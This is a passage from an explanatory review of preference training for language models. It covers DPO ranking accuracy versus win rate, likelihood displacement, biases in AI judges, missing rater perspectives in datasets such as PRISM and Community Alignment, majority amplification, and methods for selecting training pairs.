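Here $\delta$ is the trained model's preference margin and $c$ is the reference model's advantage for the rejected answer, both in nats. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model from the loss. A pair changes order at $\delta = 0$, when its loss reaches $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$. The factor also changes how hard training pushes on a misranked pair from the start. For a pair with $c = 20$ at $\beta = 0.1$:

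| $\gamma$ | Pair's initial weight in the gradient | Loss needed to flip the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

A smaller $\gamma$ therefore makes it easier to correct the ranking. Chen and colleagues trained models with $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and compared the best model for each value. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was at least 1.25, just above the value of 1 used in ordinary DPO. Among models whose weights had moved far from their starting point, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate.

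Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in its first, long stage of training. Their experiments are compatible with this explanation but don't test it. They also don't establish a safe distance that other developers could use, because they cover one small model, one dataset and one judge, and measure distance by how far the weights moved. A win rate based on 500 answers also has a standard error of about two percentage points.

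A comparison by Tang and colleagues, described in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), gives some independent support for the pattern. Models trained on a fixed dataset were better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but models trained on new answers they generated themselves wrote better answers. Larger models showed the same difference.

More accurate rankings don't guarantee better answers in RLHF either, where a separate model does the ranking. For each of two datasets, Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge model and used it both to label the pairs and to measure win rates. They then trained Pythia 2.8B with rewards either from that judge or from a reward model that matched only 81 to 83% of the judge's labels. The less accurate reward model led to higher win rates on both datasets at all four values of $\beta$ they tried. On HH-RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the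 win rate over the starting model was 69% with the reward model and 50% with the judge. Accuracy wasn't the only difference between the two, because the judge scored each answer against a randomly drawn one, which probably made its rewards noisier. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well the optimisation went mattered more than how accurate the preferences were.

### How both answers can become less likely

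DPO trains a model to widen the gap between two answers, which it can do while making both less likely. Suppose training changes the log-probabilities of the painkiller answers like this:

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer (preferred) | −45 | −50 |
| Cautious answer (rejected) | −40 | −51 |

The model now ranks the pair correctly, and the loss on it has fallen. But the direct answer is about 150 times less likely than before, and the cautious one is about 60,000 times less likely. Other answers must have become more likely, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on which ones.

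In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's probability during such training "likelihood displacement". They produced it in a simple setting, where a model had to say in a single token whether it agreed with a statement. After fine-tuning three models on the preferred tokens, they trained each with DPO on just one prompt. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run.

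The lost probability went to different responses depending on the pair. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". But when they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

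To see how training on "No" can produce "Yes", consider how a model chooses a token. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, $h$, and has another list, $v$, for each token. A token's score is the product $v \cdot h$, and a higher score means a higher probability. The DPO gradient moves $h$ in the direction $v_w - v_l$, the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' lists. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for how negative the token is and one for how mild it is. If "No" is $(3, 1)$ and "Never" is $(4, -1)$, the difference is $(-1, 2)$, which means less negative and milder. Moving $h$ by half that amount has these effects:

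| Token | $v$ | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | (3, 1) | −0.5 | 80% | 44% |
| "Never" (rejected) | (4, −1) | −3.0 | 15% | 0.7% |
| "Yes" | (−3, 1) | +2.5 | 5% | 55% |

Training raises "No" from about 5 times as likely as "Never" to 65 times as likely, so the ranking improves. But the model now usually outputs "Yes", because what "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out of the difference between them. Real models have thousands of numbers per token, and training changes those numbers too, but Razin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their analysis. The more similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are, the more the preferred one tends to lose probability.

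A log-probability of −45 for a long answer means that the model would practically never write that exact text, even before training. A further fall therefore matters only if other answers with the same content also become less likely, which can happen with full-length answers. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

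*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fall on test data as well as on the training pairs. This could explain why Pythia's win rate fell while its ranking accuracy rose, but Chen and colleagues did not track which outputs gained probability in those runs.

### Objections to ranking accuracy

One objection to ranking accuracy is that it penalises long answers. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user says that they will look up reviews of a VPN service. The preferred answer is a long paragraph about comparing VPNs, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher, but this doesn't show that the model ranks answers badly, since any particular long paragraph is very improbable. Comparing the same pairs before and after training removes this initial disadvantage, but the change can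 also depend on length. If training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 200-token answer loses 2 nats and a four-token answer loses 0.04. After DPO, the loss on the VPN pair had risen from 0.693 to 3.05, so training had moved this pair in the wrong direction. Testing on pairs of answers with similar lengths would avoid most of the problem.

Length-normalised scores treat long answers more fairly but don't measure how likely the model is to write them. Suppose the direct painkiller answer has 20 tokens with an average probability of 0.5 per token, and the cautious one has 60 tokens with an average of 0.6. The normalised score is higher for the cautious answer, even though the model is about 20 million times as likely to write that exact direct answer. Neither comparison measures how often the model gives cautious advice in any wording, but sampling a hundred answers and counting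 the cautious ones gives an estimate. Normalised scores can still be useful for training. SimPO, a variant of DPO that trains on the average log-probability per token, had higher win rates than DPO in all four comparisons in *AMaPO*.

A model can rank preference pairs well and still write poorly, as the "banana" model shows. In practice, preference training starts from a model that already writes well, so the risk is small until training has changed the model a lot. The Pythia experiments support using ranking accuracy early in training, together with a measure of how much the model has changed.

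The last objection is that even perfect training may not give the preferred answer the higher probability, so a low ranking accuracy may not be a failure. To allow for this, one can compare the measured accuracy with the idealised ranking accuracy. Where several raters have voted, one can also check whether the implicit reward margin matches the score difference implied by their votes. Both comparisons help to distinguish the effects of poor training from those of an objective that keeps the model close to its reference, though neither improves the model's behaviour for users.

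### When style outweighs quality

A good average score can also conceal what a model's rankings depend on. *AMaPO* reports results on RM-Bench, a test that separates pairs by whether the better answer also has the better style. These are the results for four training methods applied to Mistral 7B Base, along with each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length:

| Method | Better answer has better style | Same style | Better answer has worse style | Average | Win rate |
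|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 58.7% | 18.7% | 55.8% | 15.1% |
| SimPO | 86.3% | 58.7% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 21.5% |
| α-DPO | 86.6% | 62.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% | 17.2% |
| *AMaPO*'s method | 86.4% | 62.5% | 25.4% | 58.1% | 24.3% |

The DPO model's accuracy falls by 71 percentage points when the style advantage moves from the better answer to the worse one. A ranking based only on style would score 100%, 50% and 0% across the three columns, and one based only on quality would score the same in all three. In log-odds, DPO's scores are about 2.2, 0.35 and −1.5. These fit a sum in which better quality adds 0.35 and style adds or subtracts 1.8, so style counts about five times as much as quality.

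The other methods reduce this dependence only a little. Across all four starting models in *AMaPO*, no method scored above 25.6% when the better answer had the worse style, although guessing would give 50%. These figures may be reward accuracies rather than ranking accuracies, because *AMaPO* doesn't distinguish the two. In either case, the models' preferences follow style much more than quality.

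The table also shows that ranking and win rate correspond only loosely. DPO has both the lowest average and the lowest win rate, as it does for the other three starting models. But α-DPO has the highest average here and a lower win rate than SimPO. Comparisons between different starting models are even less informative. DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct has an average of only 53.4% on RM-Bench but a win rate of 40.3%, far above any in the table. That model was already much better at following instructions before this round of training.

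### Faults in AI-judged win rates

Win rate is an imperfect check on ranking accuracy because the AI judges that usually measure it have their own biases, including some about style. Tripathi and colleagues found that a change of tone can flip a judge's verdict, so a model that learns to favour style over quality may win more often as a result.

Answer length can decide which of two methods appears better. In *AMaPO*'s results for Mistral 7B Instruct, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) beats DPO by 28.8% to 24.9% on the raw win rate. After adjustment for length, DPO is ahead by 26.8% to 23.8%.

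Researchers commonly deal with position bias by showing each pair to the judge in both orders. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does this and counts ties as half a win:

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{W + T/2}{N}$$

Here $W$ is the number of wins, $T$ the number of ties and $N$ the number of verdicts. Swapping the order stops position bias from favouring one model, but the biased verdicts still pull the result towards 50%. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders for 30% of pairs and gives the new model a 60% win rate in the rest, the measured win rate is 57%.

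Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. To avoid this, *Judging with Confidence* used a judge based on Qwen to compare two versions of Gemma. Judges also differ in how closely they match human rankings. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) used four language models to compare samples of text written without a prompt. Nemotron 3 Ultra's ranking of the text generators correlated at 0.67 with the human ranking, while MiniMax-M3's had almost no correlation because the model often rated both samples poor and declared a tie. Judges may agree better on answers to a user's question, which are easier to compare.

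Win rates also become unreliable when the text is very bad. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) stopped using them after GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not reliably pick the more coherent of two answers when one or both barely resembled natural language. If preference training damaged a model that badly, random verdicts would pull its win rate back towards 50% and hide part of the damage. Developers should therefore read some of the answers themselves when a model has moved far from its reference.

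### What ranking accuracy is still good for

Developers can calculate ranking accuracy at every checkpoint without generating text or paying a judge, so they can use it to check whether the model is learning to rank the answers in its training data as labelled, and which pairs it fails to learn. Reporting the average log-probability of the preferred answers as well would show whether those answers are becoming less likely.

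Ranking accuracy is less suitable for choosing the final model. Zhang and Ranganath recommend selecting checkpoints by win rate instead of loss, and the Pythia results are a reason not to use ranking accuracy either.

Ranking accuracy is most directly relevant when a system uses a model's probabilities to select an answer, for instance by collecting ten candidate answers and showing the most probable one. Chen and colleagues also warn that poor rankings could create harmful feedback loops when language models judge other models or help to train themselves. That concern applies less clearly to models that judge by writing out a verdict, because a model can correctly pick the better of two answers even if it would be more likely to write the worse one.

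## Whose preferences are missing from the data and from the trained model?

A model can rank every pair in a dataset correctly and still miss what many people want. Developers may not have asked those people, or may have given raters only answers that didn't express what they wanted. Training can also discard a preference that the dataset recorded.

In the painkiller example, the data would lack the cautious view if all ten raters liked quick answers. The same would happen if both candidate answers were direct, because nobody could vote for a cautious one. Even if four raters vote for the cautious answer, the trained model may almost never give it. Recruiting more raters solves only the first problem.

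All three problems reduce preference coverage. In learning theory, "coverage" instead refers to whether the data contain the answers the model would produce, and Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) apply this meaning to preference training. Because the data lacked this kind of coverage, training did not penalise the model that replied "banana" 99% of the time. A dataset can have one kind of coverage without the other. If all the raters came from one town, the data might include every kind of answer the model writes but reflect only that town's tastes.

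### People nobody asked

Some widely used datasets record the preferences of few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people labelled the roughly 170,000 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and that 28 of them supplied most of the labels. The published data don't show who gave which label.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to ask a wider range of people. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through a website for paid online studies. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked with chatbots. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two connected with their values, and two on something that people in their community disagree about.

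Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, and links each rating to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it.

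Because participants wrote their own prompts, leaving out a group of people would also leave out their questions. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether characteristics such as age, gender and region predicted which topics people raised. About 11% of the relationships they tested were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people in the United States asked more about abortion than people elsewhere. But the differences were modest, and 84% of small clusters of similar prompts came from people at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be.

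The choice of raters can also change which model seems best. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each picked the model with the highest average rating, then checked how well that model suited other participants. Small panels were more likely to pick a worse model. In the US sample, panels of 100 men served the whole population less well than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people picked models that did better for the population on average but worse for non-white people.

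No model was the first choice of a majority. The most popular one in the US sample had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared in an opening turn. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone. They are probably right, but the 45% is weak evidence. Participants usually chose among four answers, and even if they all had the same taste, the best model wouldn't write the best answer every time.

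PRISM still leaves out most of the world's population. All its participants speak English, and white, Western and educated people are overrepresented. The participants also do online tasks for £9 an hour, and their preferences may differ from those of neighbours who don't.

### Answers nobody could choose

Asking more people reveals more preferences only if the answers they compare differ in ways that matter to them. In PRISM, the two answers in each turn after the first came from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that these answers were more alike than the opening ones and received closer ratings. Using many models doesn't necessarily solve this, because different models may give similar answers.

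Zhang, Milli and colleagues investigated this by surveying 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used two scales derived from the World Values Survey by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and diversity.

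Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four answers to each. For most prompts, two answers expressed opposite ends of one of these scales and a third was balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers scored each person on each scale by averaging their choices, excluding any default answers. They also collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models and had GPT-4o place them on the same scales.

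People's scores were spread around the middle in every country, with many towards each end. The models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had scores within the models' range. In Hindi, some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values, so the language of a prompt can affect which values the answer expresses.

The 41% figure probably exaggerates how poorly the models served people. Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time. The main analysis excludes all these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, which gave that side two of the four options. But many of the people who chose the default may simply have liked it.

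Leaving out so many choices also makes each person's score less reliable. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts would concern the two scales, and an American who picked the default at the average rate would have only five or six usable choices across both. With so few, someone choosing at random could easily score far from the middle. Checking whether each person's choices on half the prompts predict their choices on the other half would show how much of the spread in scores reflects stable tastes.

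The evidence that candidate answers are too alike doesn't depend on people's scores. For a value $v$, such as traditional values, one can measure the coverage of a collection of candidate answers as

$$\mathrm{coverage}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one candidate answer to } x \text{ expresses } v\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this for sets of four answers, which is about as many as raters usually see. When they drew the four answers independently from one model, coverage averaged only 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. Making the model choose its words more randomly did not consistently help, because new wording often expressed the same values.

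Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values when a model wrote all four answers at once, with an instruction to make them represent diverse values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely.

### What deliberately varied answers changed

To see whether this affects training, Zhang, Milli and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and used three sources of candidate answers. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always prefers the answer that best expresses one chosen value. After training, it judged how often the new model expressed that value more than the original model did. A result of 50% means that training had no overall effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO gave these results:

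| Value the rater prefers | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The varied answers worked much better even though they came from one model instead of 21. They also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. If all four answers express a value about equally, choosing between them teaches a model little about how to express it more strongly.

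Varied answers did not help in every experiment. When the researchers put ten preferred answers in Llama 3.1 8B's prompt instead of retraining it, the result for survival values was 43% with varied answers and 49% with the answers from 21 models.

These win rates measure only which answer expresses a value more strongly, so an answer that preaches traditional values could beat a more useful one. The simulated rater also judges answers by a single value, whereas people weigh values against accuracy and usefulness. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that similar answers prevent a model from learning some preferences, but it doesn't show how much labels from real people would improve a model.

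Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used varied answers to collect real preferences. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and about two thirds are not in English. Raters chose among three varied answers and a default one in the first turn of each conversation, and among four varied answers in later turns. For 44% of the choices, raters also explained their reasons in writing.

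At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, more than in HelpSteer2 or MultiPref. Ten votes still give only a rough estimate of the share of raters who prefer an answer. If 60% of a population prefers an answer, the share in a random sample of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

The data leaves out some disagreements by design, because the researchers had a language model write the shared prompts and instructed it to avoid politics, human rights and physical health, among other subjects. The shared prompts therefore shouldn't include a question about painkillers and wine, although raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts. All raters needed some English, even if they made their choices in Hindi or Portuguese. The sample also missed the researchers' demographic targets, so they built smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity to correct some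 of the imbalance.

### Why pairs can hide groups of raters

Even if a dataset includes the right people and answers, it may not show which preferences belong together. Suppose two towns rank the direct painkiller answer (A), the cautious one (B), and the one that asks how many tablets the person means to take (C):

| | Half of the raters | The other half | Answer that nobody ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|
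| Town X | A, then B, then C | C, then B, then A | B |
| Town Y | B, then A, then C | C, then A, then B | A |

In both towns, every pair of answers splits the raters 50–50. If each rater compares only one pair, the two towns produce identical data, however many people take part. The data would also look the same if nobody had a preference and everyone flipped a coin. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three answers the same score in either town. Yet a developer who wanted to avoid giving people their least favourite answer should choose B for Town X and A for Town Y.

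Asking each rater to rank all three answers would distinguish the towns. If raters' rankings are reliable, the share of people who give each of the six possible rankings is the size of that group. Several comparisons from the same rater can also distinguish the towns, but only if the dataset records which comparisons came from the same person. In Town X, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in Town Y they all prefer C to B.

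If raters are very inconsistent, rankings of three answers are not enough to show whether their tastes differ. People who ranked the answers at random would produce all six possible rankings equally often, and so would six equal-sized groups that each firmly preferred a different ranking. Asking the same people to rank the answers again would distinguish the two cases, because only people with firm tastes would reliably repeat their rankings.

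Researchers can sometimes infer groups from pairwise comparisons alone by assuming a simple pattern of preferences within each group. Chawla and colleagues' three orderings of human answers to the car dilemmas depend on such a model, fitted to many items. This is much harder with ordinary preference data, because most prompts have only two answers, and a single result, such as 60% preferring one answer, could come from any number of groups.

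PRISM is better suited to finding groups because one person rates up to four answers in each opening turn, and those ratings imply a ranking. Community Alignment records only the favourite of the four, but the median rater made 67 choices, so researchers can look for patterns across each rater's choices. The groups they find may not match nationality. In the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, preferences on the two value scales varied a lot within each country but hardly at all between countries.

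### How training amplifies a majority

Even if the data record all ten painkiller votes, training can nearly erase the minority's preference. When the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the formula for the ideal model turns a 60–40 split among raters into a 98–2 split in the model's answers at $\beta = 0.1$. The effect depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Share of raters who prefer an answer | Model's probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
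|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this as a general result. If a share $\alpha_y$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to the only alternative, the best possible model under RLHF or DPO satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\alpha_y^{1/\beta}$$

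The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Developers reportedly typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises each share to a power between 10 and 100.

Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two answers, provided that a single score per answer can explain the preferences. Their example is a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. Suppose 55% of people would raise the minimum wage, 20% would expand education and training, 15% would introduce a basic income, and 10% would cut taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model found the four answers equally likely, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would give the minimum wage a probability of about 99.996%, and the other three answers, which 45% of people prefer, would together appear about once in 23,000 replies.

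The result also applies to kinds of answer, which matters because a model almost never repeats a text from its training data exactly. If raters care only whether advice is direct or cautious, training multiplies the probability of every direct answer by the same factor. The total probabilities of direct and cautious advice then follow the same formula as the probabilities of the two individual answers.

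A small $\beta$ doesn't always make the majority's answer dominant, because the result also depends on the reference model. When the reference model was much more likely to give the cautious answer, that answer remained more common even after perfect training on a 6–4 vote for the direct one. Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, so the formula doesn't predict exactly how often a finished model will give each answer.

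Slocum and colleagues looked for the effect in trained models. A version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO on HH-RLHF tended to give the doctor in its short stories the same name and the same relationship to the patient. On multiple-choice questions, a DPO model's confidence matched its accuracy less well than before preference training. Both findings are consistent with training that concentrates probability too much. But neither test compared the model's answers with the shares of people who preferred them, so the findings don't establish how far training amplified the majority's preferences.

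The researchers also tested political opinions. They collected 32 replies to each of 60 political statements and had GPT-4o mini rate how strongly each reply agreed. The ordinary DPO model's replies varied less than those it gave when its word choice was made more random. They also varied less than those of a model trained with soft preference learning, the researchers' modified objective. The more random setting produced some incoherent text, which may have added to the variation, but the model trained with soft preference learning remained mostly coherent. DPO's replies therefore seem to leave out positions that a similar model can express. These results don't show whether the wider range matches the views of any real population.

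Amplification can also make the next dataset worse. If the trained model gives cautious advice 1.7% of the time and developers draw four independent answers from it for new raters to compare, only about 7% of the sets will contain any cautious advice. In the other 93%, raters who want caution will be unable to choose it, so they may appear content with direct answers.

### Averages over comparisons and over groups

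Another way to look for missing preferences is to measure how well a model ranks the pairs that each group of people labelled. If group $g$ supplies $n_g$ comparisons and has an average preference margin $m_g$, one can average over the comparisons or over the $G$ groups:

$$\text{average over comparisons} = \frac{\sum_g n_g m_g}{\sum_g n_g}, \qquad \text{average over groups} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g m_g$$

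Suppose one group supplies 380 comparisons with an average margin of 10 nats, and another supplies 45 with an average of −5. The average over comparisons is 8.4, so the model appears to capture both groups' preferences well. The average over groups is 2.5, which hints at a problem, but only the separate figures show that the small group's margin is negative.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) compared these averages for raters with different levels of education. They trained Llama 3.2 1B with ordinary DPO and measured its preference margins on PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. The margins varied widely between education groups. In each dataset, groups that supplied few comparisons tended to have margins below both averages.

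Imai and colleagues interpret this as poorer alignment with under-represented groups, but answer length could produce the same pattern. At an average probability of 0.5 per token, 20 extra tokens in the preferred answer lower the margin by 14 nats. If people in a small group chose longer answers more often, their average margin would be lower even if the model had learned their preferences equally well. Imai and colleagues limited each prompt and answer to a combined 128 tokens, which reduces this effect, but answers could still differ by 20 tokens.

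Chance is another possible explanation. Imai and colleagues tested 425 comparisons from each dataset, so a group that supplied 5% of them would have only about 21. If individual margins had a standard deviation of 30 nats, that group's average would have a standard error of about 6.5 nats, compared with 2.1 for a group with 200 comparisons. Small groups' averages would therefore be far from the overall average more often, but chance alone would put them above it as often as below. Finding them mostly below it in two datasets is some evidence of a real difference, but each dataset has only a few education groups.

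The gap could also have existed before preference training. If one group's average margin rose from −20 to −10 nats and another's from −5 to 5, both would have gained 10 nats, and the remaining difference would come entirely from the reference model. The groups also wrote many of their own prompts, so some groups' questions may have been harder for the model. Showing that training neglected a group would require comparing its margins before and after training, on answers of similar length, and reporting the uncertainty for each group.

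The average over groups gives a group with 10 comparisons as much influence as one with 200, so a few unusual answers in the small group can change the average a lot. The average also depends on how researchers divide people into groups. A model could perform equally well for every education group and still fail the people in each group who prefer cautious advice.

### Should developers keep disagreement or average it away?

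A 6–4 vote for the direct painkiller answer can arise because everyone prefers that answer but raters choose the wrong one by mistake 40% of the time, or because 40% of people really want the cautious answer. In either case, a model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the direct answer 98% of the time. This is a good result if the disagreement is noise, because the model follows the shared preference more reliably than the raters did. But if the disagreement is real, the model almost never gives 40% of people the answer they want.

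Slocum and colleagues accept that favouring the majority can help when labels are noisy. They cite a 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF and note that other researchers attribute much of it to random error. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues read disagreements in two other datasets, they found that errors caused only a minority of them. The share caused by error may differ between datasets, and showing raters the same pair twice would help to measure it.

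When a chatbot knows nothing about its user, ignoring the minority's preferences can satisfy more people than reproducing the range of preferences at random. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer cautious ones. A chatbot that always answers directly satisfies 60% of people. One that answers directly 60% of the time and cautiously 40% of the time satisfies only 52%, because it often gives each kind of answer to someone who prefers the other.

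This is a good objection to giving random answers, but a weaker one to keeping minority preferences in the data and the model. A chatbot could satisfy nearly everyone by asking how much detail they want, or by using what they have already said. To do this, it must have learned what cautious advice looks like and still be able to give it. Concentrating on one kind of answer can also hurt performance. On the hardest school-level maths problems tested by Slocum and colleagues, a DPO model found the right answer within 128 attempts 49% of the time, while a model trained to keep more variety did so 58% of the time. But the DPO model did better with a single attempt at easy problems, getting 34% right compared with 24%.

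Kirk and colleagues argue for disclosing disagreement before combining votes. Otherwise, a decision about whose preferences count can look like a technical step. In their simulations, models chosen by white raters served non-white people worse, but the average rating for the whole US sample didn't show this. Someone has to look at the groups separately to notice such a loss and decide whether it is acceptable.

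Developers can treat disagreement as information without giving every preference equal weight. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people may want things that harm them or conflict with other people's interests. If four of the ten raters preferred an answer that recommended a dangerous dose, a model should not recommend that dose 40% of the time. A majority vote wouldn't solve this problem either, because if six raters preferred the dangerous answer for sounding more confident, training would amplify their mistake. To protect users from wrong doses, developers need to check the facts, whether or not they average the votes.

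Developers can collect data before settling this argument, as long as they keep the individual votes, which can't be recovered from majority labels. Publishing each vote with an anonymous rater number, as PRISM does with its ratings, lets researchers use the votes individually or combine them into majority labels.

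## Which preference pairs should be kept for training?

The DPO loss is an average over preference pairs, so developers can change what a model learns by choosing different pairs, without changing the loss. Training on a smaller dataset also takes less compute. But the usual measures of preference strength lead to conflicting choices about which pairs to keep.

### Large margins or small ones?

A large margin from a separate reward model suggests that a pair's label is right, while a large implicit reward margin suggests that the model being trained has already learned the pair and would gain little from more training on it. Earlier researchers had improved models by keeping pairs with either large reward-model margins or small implicit margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that these two rules can conflict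 on the same pair. In one of their examples, about whether Tabasco is the same thing as hot sauce, the reward-model margin is 6.9 and the implicit margin is 6.3, so the first rule would keep the pair and the second would drop it.

They combine the two using a fact from the derivation of DPO: in a perfectly trained model, the implicit reward margin equals the true reward margin. What remains to be learned is the difference, which they call the alignment potential:

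$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big| - \big|\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ the implicit reward. Two invented pairs show how it works:

| Preferred answer and rejected answer | Reward-model margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct maximum dose; dangerous dose | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Warns about stomach bleeding; omits the warning | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

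Ranking by the reward-model margin alone would put the first pair higher. The combined metric ranks the second higher because its reward-model margin is large but its implicit margin is still small. A pair with both margins near zero would also score low on the combined metric, although ranking only by small implicit margins would put it near the top.

Implicit rewards are all zero before training starts, so Huang and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead, as SimPO does. They also put the two margins on a common scale:

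$$M = \frac{|\Delta r|}{\sigma_r} - w\,\frac{|\Delta \ell|}{\sigma_\ell}$$

$\Delta r$ is the reward-model margin, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding margin's size across the dataset. The main tests used $w = 2.5$, which gave the language model's margin more weight than the reward model's.

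### When the model disagrees with the label

The absolute values in the metric matter most when the language model and the reward model disagree about which answer is better. One prompt asked what Zulu soldiers are called and told the model to reply "No answer" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage didn't contain it, but the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model favoured the correct reply by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the gap would be 11.7, about seven times the dataset's average. With them, it is 0.7, below the average of 1.3, so this mislabelled pair would probably be left out.

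That is the right outcome here, but the metric gives the same score whether the label or the model is wrong. If the label had been correct, a model that favoured the other answer by 5.5 would have had a lot to learn, and the pair would still have scored 0.7. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference model misranks, and this filter can remove the most badly misranked pairs before training begins.

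To check the choice, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 1,000 pairs from the top 10% under each version of the metric. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often when the metric used absolute values, so the filter seems to remove wrong labels. The check doesn't show how many correct labels it also removes.

They also prove that always training on the pair with the largest gap takes less than half as many steps as picking pairs at random. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and that each answer has its own adjustable score. It also uses the full gap, which would rank the Zulu pair near the top, so it doesn't justify the metric they used in practice.

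### Keeping the top 40%

Huang and colleagues ran their main test on existing datasets of answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, written by Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B and labelled by a reward model called ArmoRM. For each rule, they kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained the models on them with SimPO. All three rules beat a random 40%, and the combined metric did best. It beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 percentage points for the two models on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge. The combined metric also came first when they changed the reward model for Llama or used DPO for Gemma.

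Some of its advantage over the simpler rules may come from tuning. Huang and colleagues considered five values of $w$ and used different ones for different datasets, while the other rules have nothing to tune.

The benefit also depends on the training method. In a later experiment, the researchers had the models rewrite prompts and answer them, then added 10,000 of the resulting pairs, chosen by the metric, to a starting set of 10,000. For comparison, they added 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts instead. With SimPO, Llama's Arena-Hard win rate was 34.6% with the selected pairs and 28.5% with the ordinary ones, and Gemma's was 60.9% and 53.5%. With DPO, the differences were only 0.4 and 0.2 points. The metric may suit SimPO better because both use the average log-probability per token.

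### Mapping the quality of answers

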